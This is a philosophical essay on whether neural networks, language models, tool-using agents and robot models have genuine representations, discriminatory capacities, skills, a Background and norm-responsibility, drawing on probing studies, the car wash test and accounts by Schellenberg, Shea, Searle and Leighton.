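Cojocariu objects that a language model gets its connection to the world from human raters. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, but a model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital fails only because someone who knows the right answer marks it down. He argues that teleosemantics became plausible as a theory about animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses this plausibility when applied to systems that people select for using language well.

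Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, compares language models to PID controllers, simple devices that can keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune both until they work, and people judge whether they do. He asks why the greater complexity of language models should make a difference.

A function can result from people's selection without being borrowed from those people. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is still the dog's own. Similarly, a child learns many words because adults correct her, but the thoughts she expresses with them are hers.

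The objection is stronger if it concerns what the raters need to know. To reward the answer "Canberra" for being true, a rater has to understand it and have a belief about Australia, so the selection depends on states that already have content. The model might still acquire its own states about Australia, as a pupil would. But its content would then rest partly on human content rather than only on non-representational facts, and this kind of selection cannot explain how representation first arises. Shea sets aside functions that come from designers' intentions for a similar reason.

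Pre-training largely avoids this problem. Engineers choose the loss, and people who understood language wrote the texts, but a program can, without understanding a text, check whether the model predicted its next word. However, this standard concerns text rather than the world. Human feedback does set a standard about the world, but only by relying on people who already represent it.

Some kinds of training don't fit this contrast. If engineers reward a model for writing code that passes certain tests, a computer can run the tests without a rater. The engineers still decide what to test, but their beliefs about the code don't affect whether it passes. A state that tracks what a program will do could then acquire its function without deriving it from a rater's judgement, though only within the narrow domain of programs.

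### A map that the model has to use

The other main way to connect a network's states with the world is through structure. The distances between dots on a map match the distances between cities, and the distances between a network's activations can match them too. Williams argues that such a match is not enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. A pattern in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match gives a pattern its content only if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

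Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2 models. Suppose someone asks one of these models whether London or Brussels is closer to Paris. The table gives made-up probe readings for the two cities, in hundreds of kilometres from Paris.

| City | East | North | Distance from Paris |
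|---|---|---|---|
| London | −1.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Brussels | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

These readings agree well with a real map, and the model correctly answers "Brussels". But it might have learned the answer from a sentence in its training text and not used the map.

Williams would first ask whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relations between these activations. A researcher could edit the activations for Brussels until the probe reads 2.8 east and 4.4 north, which is 5.2 from Paris. If the model then answers "London", and comparable edits to the activations for other cities have the expected effects, the model is probably using the map.

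Williams cites an experiment on capitals that gives some evidence of this kind of sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a certain vector to a model's activations could change its answer from a country's name to the name of its capital. They extracted the vector from the model's answer about Poland, but it also worked for countries such as China and Somalia. Often it made the capital more probable without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. So models can use some relations between vectors, but researchers would have to test separately whether models also use distances between cities.

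The model might succeed because it has a map of where cities are, or because it has a map of how people use their names. Suppose people mention Paris together with London more often than with Brussels. A map of word use might then put London closer to Paris, although Brussels is geographically closer. For many other cities, the two maps could be similar, so a probe that finds the geographic map might be picking up a side effect of a map of word use.

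Williams suggests adjusting the model's activations to fit each map more closely and seeing which change improves its performance more. The right measure of performance depends on the training. It is how well the model predicts text if it has only been pre-trained, and how often its answers are true if it has also learned from human feedback.

A text-only task makes the second result harder to interpret, but it doesn't rule out that the model represents real geography. A model with only pre-training might start from the true positions of cities and use them to predict text. Even when continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could first work out the right answer and then change it.

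Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this test, according to Williams. When they moved two models' activations away from the values their probe associated with a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations towards those values helped slightly. This is evidence that the models used the spatial information. But Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing a map of word use.

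Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's training is so unlike a human life that the network's contents may not correspond to human concepts at all. A model's map, for example, might group cities by some mixture of distance, language and trade that helps with prediction and has no name.

The objection about borrowed functions also applies to Williams's proposal, since he relies on training to determine what counts as success. However, he can say that present users don't determine it. If Anna asks a chatbot about distances only to have something to copy while she practises typing, the chatbot's task doesn't become typing practice.

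### Representation without a history

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, doesn't appeal to a history of selection. He proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature, though they may not all be necessary:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature.
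- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

In the example of the cities, the model's behaviour is robust only if it still chooses Brussels when someone rewords the question or also asks about Ghent. If the activations encode locations, editing them should change the model's answers accordingly.

Yetman argues mainly against the view that language models are look-up tables, which match inputs to stored outputs. One of his examples is a colour experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples pairing colour names with codes for amounts of red, green and blue, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when the researchers changed all the pairs but kept the relations between the colours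 the same, and 13% when they paired names and codes at random.

The model probably hadn't seen the altered pairs in its training text, so remembering pairs doesn't explain the second result well. A success rate of about a third is modest, though Yetman notes that the scoring was strict and would have counted "wine" as wrong for "dark red". The experiment is better evidence that the model had learned how colours are related than that it represented colours themselves, since people's descriptions of colours have much the same structure as the colours.

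Yetman's conditions don't mention functions, so it doesn't matter whether a network's functions belong to its designers or its users. A network produced by a chance lightning strike would have the same representations as an identical network trained by engineers. But the conditions also don't determine whether the model's behaviour relates to cities or to the ways people write about cities, a question Yetman deliberately leaves open.

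Yetman also rejects Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto, so he thinks representation doesn't require success. This is right about maps, but mapmakers have already settled which city a map shows. Something also has to settle what a network's state is about, because the state may carry information about several things that all correlate with the same behaviour. Yetman gives good reasons to think that language models process information in the way cognitive scientists call representational, but his conditions don't provide a standard by which a particular state would be wrong about Brussels.

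### Representations and actions

Goldstein and Levinstein combine several theories of representation to argue that language models have internal states that carry information, affect what the models do, support familiar patterns of reasoning, match the structure of the world, and result from a process of selection. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world. The objection about borrowed functions applies only to the claim about selection, so it doesn't affect most of their evidence.

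However, the evidence comes from different networks: Othello-GPT for the effects of internal states, GPT-3 for the structure of colours and Llama-2 for maps. The case would be more convincing if one state in one model were shown to meet all the conditions for the same content. Vafa and colleagues also found that models can do well on existing tests even though their internal models of a domain are not very coherent.

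Even if language models represent the world, Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether they have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some evidence that they do. These agents divide a goal into smaller tasks, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. One could explain this behavior by saying that an agent believes there is a bug and wants to fix it.

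On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set an agent's goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. The point about memory does not apply to every system, because many now have external memory, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. That raises the question of whether the language model or the whole system has the representation. The point about goals is another version of the objection about borrowed functions, and it isn't decisive either, because an employee may adopt a goal at her manager's request and still want to achieve it.

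Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a request can make a language model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to attribute one set of goals to the model. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the different answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Researchers could test the second suggestion by checking whether a model's answers shift towards what each user seems to want or merely change with the wording.

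## Whether networks discriminate, have skills and have a Background

Training can give a function to a single state inside a network, but discrimination, skill, the Background and responsibility under norms belong to a whole perceiver, agent or speaker. The philosophers who made these requirements for representation mostly had people and animals in mind and rarely say what follows for current networks. Most verdicts about networks therefore come from applying the philosophers' accounts, not from the philosophers themselves.

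### Telling red from blue

A very simple vision network might receive the average amounts of red and blue in a picture and subtract the blue from the red. A picture of a tomato might give 200 for red and 50 for blue, so the result is 150 and the output is "red". A picture of blueberries might give 40 and 120, so the result is −80 and the output is "blue". Real classifiers have millions of weights and learn them from labelled photographs, but this simple network is enough to try out the conditions Schellenberg places on perceptual capacities.

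The network easily meets several of Schellenberg's requirements. It can repeat the subtraction on any number of pictures. The calculation is its informational base and the computer is its physical base, which she allows to be mechanical as well as biological. The network is also fallible in the way she requires. Random noise with slightly more red than blue makes it output "red" by the same calculation, although no red object is there.

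Being an artefact doesn't disqualify the network either. Schellenberg says that a computer can have a natural function, meaning one that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and that someone who discriminates things using an implant can have capacities with the same functions as anybody else's. She makes both of these claims herself, while the other verdicts on the network follow from applying her conditions. What gives a capacity its function is as unclear for the network as it is for people.

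To have the capacity for red, the network must be able to single out any red thing in good lighting. Under a bluish lamp, the tomato might give 60 and 90, and the network would output "blue". If such a lamp counts as good lighting, the simple network lacks the capacity. A network trained on photographs taken under many lamps might have it, and researchers could check by varying the lamp, the angle and the background.

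Schellenberg uses "discrimination" to mean *material discrimination*, which is registering a difference between two actual things that one is perceptually related to. A basic classifier that receives the tomato and then the blueberries gives two different outputs, but it keeps nothing from the first picture when the second arrives, so it never registers the difference between the two. If it receives a picture of Raul's red and blue surface, it combines everything into a single label. A *segmentation network* labels every point in a picture, so its output changes where the red patch meets the blue one. It seems to discriminate the patches in roughly Schellenberg's sense.

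It is harder to say whether the segmentation network singles out the red patch or merely computes that certain points are red. Schellenberg holds that replacing a tomato with a perfect duplicate changes the perceptual state of a person who sees it. The replacement would leave all the network's activations the same, but it could also leave everything in the person's brain the same, so it is not a good reason to deny that the network singles out the patch.

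A person who sees a tomato is in front of it, but a network that reads files may be processing a photograph of a tomato taken years ago, and the next file could be a computer drawing. Schellenberg requires a sensory apparatus and a suitable position in space and time, so a network connected to a live camera is a better candidate than one that reads files. Hornett, who counts the senses themselves among the perceptual capacities, would presumably ask whether the system has sight at all.

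A useful test would be to show a network two identical red balls rolling past each other. If the network follows each ball through the crossing, and its output steers a gripper to the right one, it does much of what singling out a ball enables a person to do. This would be good evidence that the network singles out the balls if singling out just is having such abilities, but it wouldn't settle the matter if singling out is a primitive kind of reference, as Openshaw and Weksler suspect. Schellenberg also describes perceptual capacities as mental capacities of a subject, and her conditions don't determine whether a network is a subject.

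### Dispositions, memories and grippers

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2023) describes a basic deep network as having a large set of dispositions, each linking a range of inputs to an output. For example, one set of pictures leads to "train" and another to "cherry". The right response to trains has little bearing on the right response to cherries, and the network has no record of its training apart from these dispositions. Training the network on something new changes its weights, which may destroy what it had already learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Human skills are usually more robust, and a tennis player who learns to volley doesn't normally forget how to serve.

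Shea thinks such a network is probably a good model of some tasks that people do without deliberate reasoning. This fits Dreyfus's claim that a feedforward network can respond in light of past examples without storing them. But the network doesn't match Ryle's description of a skilled person as ready to notice and correct her lapses. If a basic network with frozen weights labels a picture of a cherry "train", it will do so every time it receives that picture.

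Some networks go beyond fixed dispositions. Shea describes systems that record each situation they meet in a game, what they did and how much reward followed. In a new situation, the system estimates the value of a move from its results in similar ones. Suppose moving left once earned 10 points on a screen very similar to the present one and 4 points on a less similar screen. If the similarities give these results weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate for moving left is 8.5. A single bad result can change the next estimate without any change to the network's connection weights. Shea calls this processing *non-content-specific* because the system follows the same procedure whatever situations it has stored.

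A system with an added memory learns from one failure, as a skilled person can, which brings it closer to Ryle's idea of skill. But it learns by retrieving a stored record, which takes it further from Dreyfus's idea, because he thought that expert drivers don't need to compare the road with stored descriptions of earlier bends.

Text-only models can also extend what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. Millière and Buckner cite experiments with models trained only on text in which every subject stands next to its verb. The models still made the verb agree with the subject in new sentences where many words separated the two. Millière and Buckner also report the sceptical view that language models succeed mostly on inputs close to their training examples, which would explain why small changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. A model may well have a robust ability in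 grammar and a fragile one in arithmetic, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has skill in general.

Robots that learn perception and action together are the best candidates for bodily skill. The robot model RT-2, for example, represents movements as tokens, like the pieces of words that a language model produces, so one network takes in the camera image and the instruction and produces the movement. When such a robot picks up a cup, success is having the cup in its gripper. The ability therefore passes the test for a non-representational capacity, as the frog's ability to catch flies does.

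Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on physically situated or simulated agents that use language. They warn that a higher success rate doesn't show that an agent's language is better connected to the world, because the gain may come from better perception, more robot data or a better controller. They found that 81% of the papers included a comparison that separated the claimed contribution of language from its main rival explanation. Only 30 papers (28.6%) reported that an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later decision or attempt.

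That last figure is relevant to Ryle's requirement because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a revised plan counts as a correction only if it changes what the agent does next. A robot might produce the sentence "the cup has slipped" and still carry its empty gripper to the table. Some recent systems do connect new evidence with later behaviour. Hi Robot (2025) turns a person's interruptions into new commands for the robot's movements, and SAIL (2026) uses feedback from a vision-language model while it searches for what to do.

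However, the audit was about language. A robot that tightens its grip whenever the camera shows the cup slipping, without revising any plan in words, could correct its lapses well and add nothing to the 28.6%. A paper may also fail to report a correction that the robot can make. So the evidence fits the view that some robots have practical skills of the kind Dreyfus describes, at least for the tasks that researchers set them. We can conclude less from it about how often they notice and fix problems.

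### Walking to the car wash

A language model learns from text written by people who have the Background. If someone asks a current chatbot how to cut a cake, it won't recommend a lawnmower. The model may have capacities that settle what cutting a cake involves, or it may reproduce what people with those capacities usually write about cakes. We would expect different answers under these two explanations when the usual wording doesn't fit the situation.

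Early in 2026, a question of this kind spread online. Someone wants to wash her car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. She has to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through a service run by the company Opper, with no further instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, first once and then ten more times. According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 42 of the 53 models chose "walk" on the single run, and only five were right in all ten repetitions.

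In the six models that Li, Zhang and colleagues studied more closely, the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times more influence on the answer than the goal of washing the car. As the distance changed, the models' preference followed roughly the same S-shaped curve whatever the context. The influence of individual words looked more like keyword association than reasoning about what a car wash requires.

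This supports the explanation in terms of traces, at least for these models and this question. Many people have written that it is better to walk short distances, but hardly anyone has had a reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to get clean. People often have the least reason to state the assumptions they share most widely, so a system that learns only from words may find little direct evidence of them.

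The errors don't prove that the models have no Background, because people make similar ones. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, mention the *Moses illusion*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes that they don't understand the story. They respond to a familiar pattern and overlook the detail that doesn't fit, and a model may do the same when it recommends walking.

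*The Model Says Walk* extends the tests to 14 models and other unstated constraints, and reports a way to reduce the failures without extra resources. If this method works without retraining, some of the models probably had the information they needed but didn't use it. But if the method gets a model to answer correctly only after listing everything a car wash requires, the model would resemble Searle's beginner on skis, who still follows the instructor's rules.

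These results concern models from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a correct answer to the original question would now be weak evidence, because a newer model may have learned the answer from discussions of the question. Researchers would need new cases in which the usual advice is wrong for a reason nobody has written down.

A tool-using agent has to act on such assumptions, not just give an answer. *CAR-bench* tests agents as assistants in a car, with 58 tools for navigation, charging and similar tasks. A simulated user makes requests that may be incomplete or ambiguous, and the agent may have to ask a question, look something up or recognize that it lacks a necessary tool. Agents completed many more tasks at least once than they completed consistently. An agent that gets such a request right once may therefore have the ability only in the weak sense that it can succeed by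 chance.

None of these researchers tests directly for Searle's Background. If we define the Background by what it does, whether a system has one depends on how reliably it handles new cases, and in the early-2026 results most of the tested models fell well short of what the car wash question required. But Searle says the Background must be mental, and if he is right, even perfect results wouldn't settle whether a system has one.

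### Norms and missing intentions

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the capacity to follow norms and adjust when something goes wrong, from *norm-responsibility*, the capacity to recognize that the norms apply to oneself, to own one's commitments and to answer for them. He argues that language models have norm-sensitivity but completely lack norm-responsibility.

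In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user says she meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologizes and describes the Texan city. Leighton counts this as real participation in a linguistic practice, because the model responds to the correction and the conversation succeeds. But he thinks the model apologizes because training rewarded such replies. If a user corrects a model for calling Sydney the capital of Australia, the model may repeat the mistake in a new conversation.

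Leighton holds that a responsible speaker treats her claims as her own, acknowledges when they conflict with the evidence, defends them with reasons and bears the consequences. He doesn't think written-out reasoning or a stored memory provides any of this. A model can retrieve an earlier claim and still be under no pressure to reconcile it with its current output.

This accurately describes many systems, but Leighton supports it in two ways that don't fit together well. He says his analysis concerns current architectures, and he cites behaviour such as contradictions between conversations. An agent that searched its past claims, found the contradictions and withdrew one side might no longer behave like that. Yet he also says the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it. If no behaviour could close the gap, the contradictions don't show that it exists, and he needs another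 argument that the agent lacks the required self-awareness.

He assigns responsibility for what a model says to its developers, its users and the organizations that deploy it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* disputes this kind of solution. A promise or an assertion always creates commitments to someone, and the paper argues that treating the chatbot as another party's proxy doesn't settle who has those commitments. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that nobody at the shop has considered. The paper argues that responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself. It regards this as a dilemma, because one way to avoid that result is to deny that such machines speak at all.

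Brandom holds that making a claim involves undertaking a commitment. So if Leighton is right, a model produces sentences that people can treat as claims without claiming anything itself. Haugeland requires a commitment to getting things right, which would exclude the models for much the same reason. Both conclusions come from combining the two philosophers' accounts with Leighton's description of the models.

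A more radical argument concerns the sentences themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows.

1. A language model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

To defend the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the situation favoured the other reading.

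They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. Any string of sounds or letters could mean endlessly many things, and different communities have different conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so they think the speaker's intention has to determine which convention she is using. They add that intentions aren't enough by themselves, because nobody can make a word mean whatever she likes.

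Leighton objects that a similar argument treats one theory of meaning, Grice's, as a requirement for language. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates without intending anyone to recognize her intention. Someone might scribble "It's raining" absentmindedly, and a passer-by could still rely on the note. Leighton compares a model's outputs to maps and inscriptions, which have content because people use and correct them.

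The child is a good counterexample to Grice's elaborate conditions, but she clearly wants the biscuit, so she doesn't show that meaning requires no intentions at all. The note doesn't settle the matter either, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, and they could say the same about the note. But it is odd to say that a correct train time on a screen means nothing because of how the machine produced it, when the same words in a printed timetable mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that people with intentions wrote the timetable.

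The second premise is also open to dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly with the vector grounding problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think some models can solve. Grzankowski and colleagues think people's ordinary practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to chatbots.

Even if the argument is sound, it applies to what a model says and not to its activations. One of Othello-GPT's states can track the square D5 without Othello-GPT intending anything. The argument also can't show that a model represents nothing, because an intention is itself a representation and the second premise assumes that the model lacks the relevant ones. Leighton's more generous verdict doesn't support the claim that a model does represent, because the content it grants to the model's sentences depends on the people who use them, as does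 the content of a pocket calculator's display.

### When a probe can decode a skill

A network separates red from blue by means of its activations, and a probe could very probably read the colour from them. In a basic deep network, Shea identifies the representations with these same patterns of activation, whose transformation from layer to layer gives the network its dispositions. This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that skills are the non-representational ground of content and who also relies on probes to find content:

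- If a probe's success is enough for content, then the states that realize the skill have content, and the skill no longer seems non-representational.
- If a probe's success isn't enough for content, then the probe hasn't shown that the network represents anything.

The same dilemma arises for brains. When patient DF posts a card through a slot, activity in her brain must carry information about the slot's angle, and a researcher with good enough instruments could decode it. If this made her skill representational, probably every human skill would be representational too. The dilemma is therefore a problem for the idea of non-representational skill in general, and gives no special reason to deny skills to networks.

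Tree rings show that being able to decode information from a state isn't enough to give the state content, but the problem remains. Suppose a researcher also edits the network's activations and its output changes from "red" to "blue", and that training gave the edited state the function of tracking colour. The state then meets much stronger conditions for content than a probe can establish, and it is still the state that realizes the skill.

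One response is to distinguish the content of a perceiver's states from any content in the states of its parts. Schellenberg places the use of a perceptual capacity at the level of mental states, and the processing of information at a lower level that supports it. She holds that the upper level can be grounded in the lower without being identical to it. A decoder would then find information in the perceiver's parts, but the perceiver might not represent anything merely by having the capacity. This response works for both brains and networks. But if the states of the parts have content, the capacities she describes can explain only the content of the whole perceiver's states, and another theory, such as teleosemantics, would have to explain the content of the parts' states.

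A better answer, at least for defenders of the constitution claim, is that the states behind a non-representational capacity may have content, as long as one can describe the capacity without mentioning that content. For example, one can describe the capacity to sort apples by colour without saying that the sorter's states represent colours, even if they do. If the constitution claim is true, one should expect to find content where such capacities are exercised, so finding it in the states that realize a skill would not refute the theory.

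Dreyfus can't give this answer, since he holds that absorbed skill involves no representation at all. Hutto and Myin can't give it either, since they say the same about basic minds. They have to insist that information, use and function together still don't amount to content. This position is consistent, but it means they can't use most of the evidence that anyone could offer for content in a network or a brain.

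### Two inferences in opposite directions

The premise that a system represents things only if it has certain non-representational capacities can support opposite conclusions about the same network. One person could argue that probes and edits show that the network represents things, so it must have the capacities. Another could argue that the network lacks the capacities, so the states that researchers have decoded don't represent anything. Both arguments are valid, so choosing between them depends on whether there is better evidence for the representations or for the absence of the capacities.

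The argument from representations to capacities risks using "represents" in two senses. Probes and edits can show that a part of Othello-GPT meets Harding's criteria for representation, relative to a task that researchers chose. The premise about capacities usually concerns the beliefs and perceptions of a whole subject, and attributing those is a much stronger claim. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, make a similar point about reasoning. Seeing involves inference, because the early visual system has to work out what is in front of the eyes from ambiguous information, but nobody thinks that a person performs those inferences when she sees a cup. So even if a language model has a capacity that requires inference, it doesn't follow that the model itself infers anything. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suspect that such models, if they think at all, move from one thought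 to another only by association.

It is hard to show that a capacity is missing, which is a problem for the argument from missing capacities. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The tutor should doubt that she understands arithmetic, since she may have memorized the answers. Similarly, when a model fails on a variant of a task, we should be less confident that it has the capacity that seemed to explain its earlier successes.

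But one failure rarely shows that a model lacks a capacity, because the failure may have another explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception rather than of thought. The car wash errors are harder to explain this way, because the models received all the relevant words.

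Sometimes we can tell without testing that a capacity is missing. A text-only model has no camera, so it can't discriminate red things by sight on any of these accounts. This shows only that its states aren't visual perceptions of red. A person blind from birth can't see red either, but she has beliefs about red things, many learned from other people. To conclude that the model has no representations of colour at all, one would have to show that it lacks every capacity that could support them, including whatever allows her to learn from testimony.

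Researchers therefore have to test a network's capacities separately from its representations. They could use the two red balls to test whether the network singles things out, and a probe can't replace that test. If the network loses track of a ball, they shouldn't infer that none of its activations represents a colour.

In the table below, a verdict or finding marked with a name is the named researchers' own, and one marked "applied" follows from applying an account to the system.

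| Requirement | Vision classifier | Text-only model | Tool-using agent | Robot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Sorts pictures; a segmentation network also registers differences within one, but singling out is in doubt (applied) | Cannot discriminate things perceptually, since it has no senses (applied) | The same as the text-only model, unless one of its tools is a camera (applied) | The strongest candidate, with a live camera and a way to act on one object; singling out is still in doubt (applied) |
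| Skill | A large set of dispositions, and a good model of some automatic human tasks (Shea) | Sensitive to grammar in new kinds of sentence (Millière and Buckner); fragile elsewhere | Can retry after a failure, which is closer to Ryle's idea of skill (applied) | Succeeds at physical tasks; 28.6% of audited papers on agents that use language report correction after an observed outcome (Guo and colleagues) |
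| Background | Little to test, since it interprets no requests (applied) | Handles many unstated assumptions, but most early-2026 models failed the car wash question (applied) | Inconsistent with incomplete requests (*CAR-bench*) | Handling solid objects is close to Searle's own examples, but the audit doesn't test for a Background (applied) |
| Norms | Meets or fails a standard set by its training (applied) | Sensitive to norms but not responsible under them (Leighton) | Retrieving its earlier claims doesn't make them its commitments (Leighton) | No more responsible than the text-only model on Leighton's account (applied) |
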